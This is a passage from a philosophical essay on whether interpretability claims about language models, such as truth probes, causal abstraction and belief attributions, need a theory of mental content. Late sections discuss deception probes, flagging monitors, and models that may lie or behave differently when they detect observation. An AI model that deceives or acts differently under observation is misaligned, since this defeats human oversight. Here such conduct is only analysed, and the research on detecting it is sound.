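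*The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (Egan, 2018) illustrates this with David Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges. The system takes in light intensities at points in an image, smooths out noise and calculates how sharply the intensity changes from point to point. In a much simplified version, the intensities along one row are 10, 10, 10, 50 and 50, so the differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40 and 0. The calculation would be the same if the numbers were prices. To explain how the calculation helps an animal see, the theorist adds the fact that, in the animal's surroundings, sharp changes in intensity usually occur at physical boundaries, such as the edge of an object.

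Egan thinks the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and this fact about the surroundings are enough to explain why the animal succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Saying that the 40 represents an edge only connects this explanation to the theorist's original question of how the animal sees edges. The gloss also lets the theorist sort the system's results into accurate ones and mistakes. For example, a 40 produced by a shadow is a mistake under the gloss "edge".

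For grammatical number, the function could be the probe's w·h + b, if the model's later layers compute something similar. The fact about the surroundings is that positive values usually accompany plural subjects in English text. The gloss is "The model represents the subject as plural". Whether the gloss should mention the subject or the nearest noun would then depend partly on what the researcher wants to explain. Egan says that a theorist may likewise interpret the frog's state as meaning "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether she is explaining the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works. This turns the conservative's hardest problem into a choice, but the drawback is that two researchers with different purposes could disagree about whether an activation pattern is wrong after "The keys to the cabinet" without either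 being mistaken.

A commenter on Egan's summary objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan replied that theorists do describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but their explanation need not use those terms. This seems right. A chemist can explain why bread smells good by referring only to molecules.

Shagrir raises a more serious problem in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. The mathematical function may itself depend on interpretation. Suppose an electronic gate's output is high exactly when at least one of its two inputs is high. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for 1, but it computes AND if low voltage stands for 1, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir describes a case in which the OR reading explains a system's movement in one scenario and the AND reading explains it in another. The problem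 is less pressing for language models because programmers have already settled by convention which numbers the voltages stand for. But this means that even the mathematical description of a model relies on a human practice.

Gonçalves (2025) also draws on Egan's account in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, which defends the kind of enactivism that starts from how living things maintain themselves. Gonçalves argues that this enactivism can keep representations if their content is only a gloss. Hutto and Myin ask how content could arise from covariation. Gonçalves answers that it doesn't have to, because scientists attribute content to neural states as a tool for explaining what the brain does.

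This argument dissolves the hard problem for brain mechanisms largely by agreeing with the radicals that such mechanisms have no content of their own. Applied to language models, it would let researchers keep saying "represents" without meeting either standard. The argument is less complete for people. Gonçalves suggests, more briefly, that a person's beliefs and desires may be useful fictions, whereas Hutto and Myin hold that the content of language users' claims is real. Someone also has to give the gloss. When a researcher says that a state represents an edge, her colleagues can dispute her claim, so her words need content that isn't just another gloss.

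### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers who want to explain a model by what it computes need a way to establish what it computes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose comparing the effects of intervening on the model with the effects of intervening on a simple algorithm.

Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. Two diamonds and two smiling faces should get a "yes". Two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face should get a "no". An obvious algorithm is

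- B₁ = 1 if the first two pictures match, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if the second two pictures match, otherwise 0
- C = 1, meaning "yes", if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

A small network, simplified from the one that Geiger and colleagues describe, codes each picture as a 0 or a 1 and calculates

- u₁ = max(0, a₁ − a₂) and u₂ = max(0, a₂ − a₁)
- u₃ = max(0, a₃ − a₄) and u₄ = max(0, a₄ − a₃)
- y = |(u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄)|

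and answers "yes" if y is 0. No single unit in this network corresponds to B₂. But u₃ and u₄ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a researcher might propose that the two units together play the part of B₂. To test this, she

1. runs the network on (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair matches, and gets u₄ = 1, y = 1 and the answer "no",
2. runs it on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and saves u₃ = 0 and u₄ = 0,
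3. runs the first input again with the saved values in place of u₃ and u₄, and gets y = 0 and the answer "yes", and
4. sets B₂ to 1 in the algorithm, leaves B₁ at 1, and also gets "yes".

If the network and the algorithm agree for every intervention of this kind, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

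Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In one that had learned this task, Geiger and colleagues found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables directly. They found a match once they rotated the space of activations, so that the variables corresponded to directions in that space instead of neurons.

Rotation is a simple translation, but more complicated ones make the test too easy to pass. According to a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues describe, if any translation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

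For example, suppose a circuit computes B₁, and then computes the final answer in one step from all four pictures, without separately working out whether the last two are the same. A researcher can still recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ and the answer agree. If the first two pictures differ and the answer is "no", the last two must be the same. But to change B₁ without changing this recovered B₂, she has to rewire part of the circuit rather than just replace a value. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a match gives her control over the circuit, but doubt that it gives a good explanation of how the circuit solved the task.

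### Does the match yield representation?

Geiger and colleagues apply Harding's criteria to the algorithm. B₂ carries information about whether the faces match, the algorithm uses that information, and B₂ would be incorrect if someone set it to 0 when both faces were smiling. The part of a network that plays the role of B₂ could then inherit its content. However, they assume that the inputs stand for shapes and faces. Causal abstraction can extend content from a system's inputs and outputs to the states between them, but someone who doubts that the inputs have content has no reason to think the other states do.

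It is also difficult to say when a network is in error. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it wrongly treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, but a second algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network did what it should. We can call the network's state mistaken only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits less well. The same choice arises for grammatical number. Some of a model's states are errors under the rule "track the subject" but might be correct under the rule "track the subject unless a plural noun comes between it and the verb".

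Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, and a conservative could use this tendency as a source of natural correctness conditions. Or the simpler algorithm might predict new cases better. If a child who can compare faces also solves the task with arrows pointing up and down, we can predict this better from a general ability to compare than from a list of faces and exceptions. Geiger and colleagues report a similar result for language models. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped them predict what it would do with variants of a task. Egan could accept prediction as a reason, because it concerns what the description is useful for.

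For most causal questions, researchers can replace talk of content with an algorithm whose matches to the model have been well tested. The algorithm supports claims about content only if researchers also have a view about what the inputs mean and a reason to count some departures from the algorithm as mistakes.

### Is it harmful to use one word in several senses?

Some philosophers would let researchers use "representation" without deciding between these views. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the loose use of the word in neuroscience. They argue that neuroscientists use it because they hope to explain capacities such as memory and perception, and don't yet know what a successful explanation will look like. The explanation may refer to single neurons, whole networks or processes that unfold over time, so defining the word precisely now could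 rule out the right one.

Their example is cells in the retina, which respond to pressure as well as to light. This is why people see flashes when they press on their closed eyes. Because scientists are trying to explain vision, they say that the cells represent light. Covariation alone wouldn't justify choosing light over pressure.

Scientists are unsure how to use the word "representation". In four experiments by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, neuroscientists and psychologists read short descriptions of brain activity and were generally unsure whether to call it a representation, according to a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. Favela and Machery mention in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* that one advantage of keeping an imprecise concept is that people in different disciplines can all use it.

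Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa write about brains, but part of their argument also applies to language models. Researchers don't yet know whether neurons, directions or larger spaces will best explain what a model does, so it makes sense to leave open what the vehicles are. But the argument doesn't justify using one word for decodability, use and content, since researchers already have separate tests for the first two. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa also say that scientists should avoid harmful ambiguity where they can.

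More experiments also may not settle what "represents" should mean. One commenter on their article objected that no amount of data about firing rates will ever determine what a neural state is about. A conservative would disagree, since evidence about how a state got its function could bear on its content. But that evidence helps only someone who already accepts a theory connecting function with content.

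### Probes for truth

Whether researchers need such a theory matters most for truth. They train a truth probe the same way as a probe for number, but on statements labelled "true", such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", or "false", such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". If the probe then labels new statements correctly, they often conclude that the model represents truth.

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, which they presented as revealing a model's internal beliefs, worked in roughly this way. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the probe had been trained on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that it did not generalise to negated ones, so whatever it had detected was not truth in general.

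Bürger and colleagues later found that models seem to use two directions for truth. One works for affirmative and negated statements alike, and the other is sensitive to whether the statement contains a negation. An example with invented numbers shows how this could cause a probe to give wrong answers. Let the general direction have the value 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let the other have the value 2 for true affirmative and false negated statements, and −2 for false affirmative and true negated ones. Training a probe only on affirmative statements gives it no pressure to separate the two directions, since their values always have the same sign for those statements. Suppose the probe learns to add the first value to twice the second, and answers "true" when the total is positive. It would then classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly.

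| Statement | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction | Probe's total | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | 1 | 2 | 5 | true |
| Oslo is in Peru | −1 | −2 | −5 | false |
| Oslo is not in Norway | −1 | 2 | 3 | true |
| Oslo is not in Peru | 1 | −2 | −3 | false |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. But its outputs perfectly match whether Oslo is in the country that the statement mentions. We could say that the model misrepresents "Oslo is not in Norway" as true, or that the probe detects a state that correctly registers where Oslo is and is unaffected by the "not". This is the same kind of choice as the earlier one between the subject and the nearest noun, and training the probe on negated statements as well would resolve it in this case.

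Other alternatives are harder to rule out. Friedman and Duede point out that nearly all the statements that researchers label "true" are also reasonable, widely known or accepted by experts. A probe for any of these properties could score almost as well as a probe for truth. They also report more encouraging results. Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth, which carries over between datasets, and that interventions can make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. In 2025 Bao and colleagues tested truth directions on logically transformed statements and question answering. Friedman and Duede count that work among the studies suggesting that many of the earlier problems can be overcome.

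### From truth to belief

Even a perfect truth probe would not show that a model believes anything. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers call it a belief, which Friedman and Duede summarise:

- **Accuracy:** the states should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, and their truth should help explain its success.
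- **Coherence:** they should fit together, so that the system doesn't take both a statement and its negation to be true.
- **Uniformity:** they should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** they should guide what the system does.

A researcher can test versions of all four conditions without presupposing content, although two of them mention truth or consistency and so seem to require it. For accuracy, she compares the probe's output with labels that people have checked. For coherence, she checks that a statement and its negation get opposite answers, which the probe in the table fails to give for both pairs. For uniformity, she trains the probe on cities and tests it on chemistry. For use, she changes the activations and looks for the expected change in the model's output. A state that passed every test would be a good candidate for the gloss "belief". A conservative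 would still want to know what made the state true or false before anyone chose the labels.

Friedman and Duede find better evidence for accuracy and uniformity than for use, where Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence unclear. But their main objection is that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means relying on something in deciding what to do without necessarily believing it. A hiker who doubts that a footbridge is closed may still plan her route as if it were, because the detour is short and a wasted walk would be long. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and should stay the same across contexts. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the hiker does. A probe trained on a single set of labelled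 statements can't show the difference.

Friedman and Duede therefore think that research on internal states should start from behaviour in varied settings. They borrow an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017, that nobody could learn that flight exists by studying an ostrich feather. Krakauer and colleagues also describe weakly electric fish, which scientists had long studied by applying electrical signals to the whole body. The scientists realised that prey produces much more localised signals only after they watched the fish hunt. When they tested localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

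A 2025 study by Geng and colleagues shows what the approach looks like for language models:

1. They asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of utensils to use.
2. Some models then argued opposing sides or tried to persuade one another, while others read documents or did research on the subject.
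3. They asked the same questions and offered the same choices again.

Geng and colleagues counted a model's response to the question as its stated belief and its choice of tool as its behaviour, so they needed no probe. Both the stated beliefs and the tool choices shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede note that we can report this result without assuming that the models believed anything.

Behavioural tests like these can help researchers decide whether a state works more like belief or acceptance, but not whether it has content. Both attitudes have content on the ordinary view, and a radical could describe either pattern of behaviour without mentioning an internal state that is true or false. Behaviour may also be misleading in the very cases where researchers suspect deception. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act strategically and behave differently when they detect that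 someone is observing them. A probe is attractive in such cases because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour.

### Rewriting the claim

Suppose a researcher says, "The model represents this statement as false." Without content, she could say:

*When the model processes this statement, the probe's score falls in the range typical of statements that people have labelled false, and moving the activations out of that range changes the model's later output in the ways we have measured.*

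This version is clumsy, but it supports most of what she does with the original.

If the model has usually answered "no" when asked whether a low-scoring statement is true, she can predict its next answer from the score. The original sentence seems to support more predictions, but one of them, that negating the statement would reverse the score, failed for Azaria and Mitchell's probe. The rewritten version requires her to list the conditions under which she tested the relation, which helps when the relation might not hold under a new condition.

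**Steering** needs only a causal relation. She adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations,

h′ = h + αw

and records how the output changes for different values of α. Whether the direction means "true" or "widely believed" makes no difference to these measurements, although it may matter when she decides which other outputs to check for side effects.

A **monitor** uses the score to decide which answers a person should look at. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would want to stop 100 of a model's 10,000 answers. The monitor flags 80 of these, along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged answers are then ones the reviewers would want to stop. They can use these numbers to decide whether the monitor is worth running, without asking what the score is about. A monitor doesn't even need to use activations. Friedman and Duede cite work,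 which Duede co-wrote, showing that made-up answers tend to read more like stories than accurate ones do, and they suggest checking unusually story-like answers more carefully. Such a monitor would be less useful for a model asked to write fiction.

The rewriting works less well for claims about belief and lying. A researcher who means only that a state passes the four tests can say so, but she usually means more. If a model tells a user that Quito is north of Bogotá, someone who says the model lied is claiming that the model took the sentence to be false, and the rewriting removes that claim.

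### Can researchers supply the missing standard?

A defender of the proposal can reply that researchers supply correctness conditions from outside. They can use an atlas to establish that the sentence about Quito is false, whatever is happening inside the model. They can also agree to treat the probe's score as a measure of whether the model takes a sentence to be true. They would then record a high score for the false sentence as a mistake and a low score as a possible lie.

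The reply works well for mistakes. A user who planned a journey around the model's false sentence has been misled, even if no activation pattern was false. We can then use Egan's gloss to sort the internal processing into runs that led to correct answers and runs that didn't.

A low score together with a false sentence is much weaker evidence of a lie. The same combination could occur when a user asks for wrong options for a quiz, or for a speech by a dishonest character. To separate these cases, researchers would need the kind of behavioural evidence that Friedman and Duede recommend. They could test whether the combination becomes rarer when the false answer gives the model no advantage, or when the user can easily check the answer. If it did, researchers could reasonably call the pattern "strategic falsehood", and a company could decide to withdraw the model because of it, without a theory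 of content.

But outside standards aren't enough for a deception probe. Polygraph examiners have agreed to treat certain readings of signs such as sweating and pulse as evidence of lying. Their agreement makes it possible for a reading to be wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the person believed what she said, and the reading's accuracy depends on that. Similarly, researchers can decide that a low score means "the model takes this to be false", but they can't decide that the score is accurate, because that depends on some fact about the model. Egan could say that this fact is just the whole pattern of causes and behaviour, which we find it useful to describe as lying. A conservative would look for an internal state that training had given the function of tracking truth. A radical would first ask whether the model takes part in the practices that make lying possible at all.
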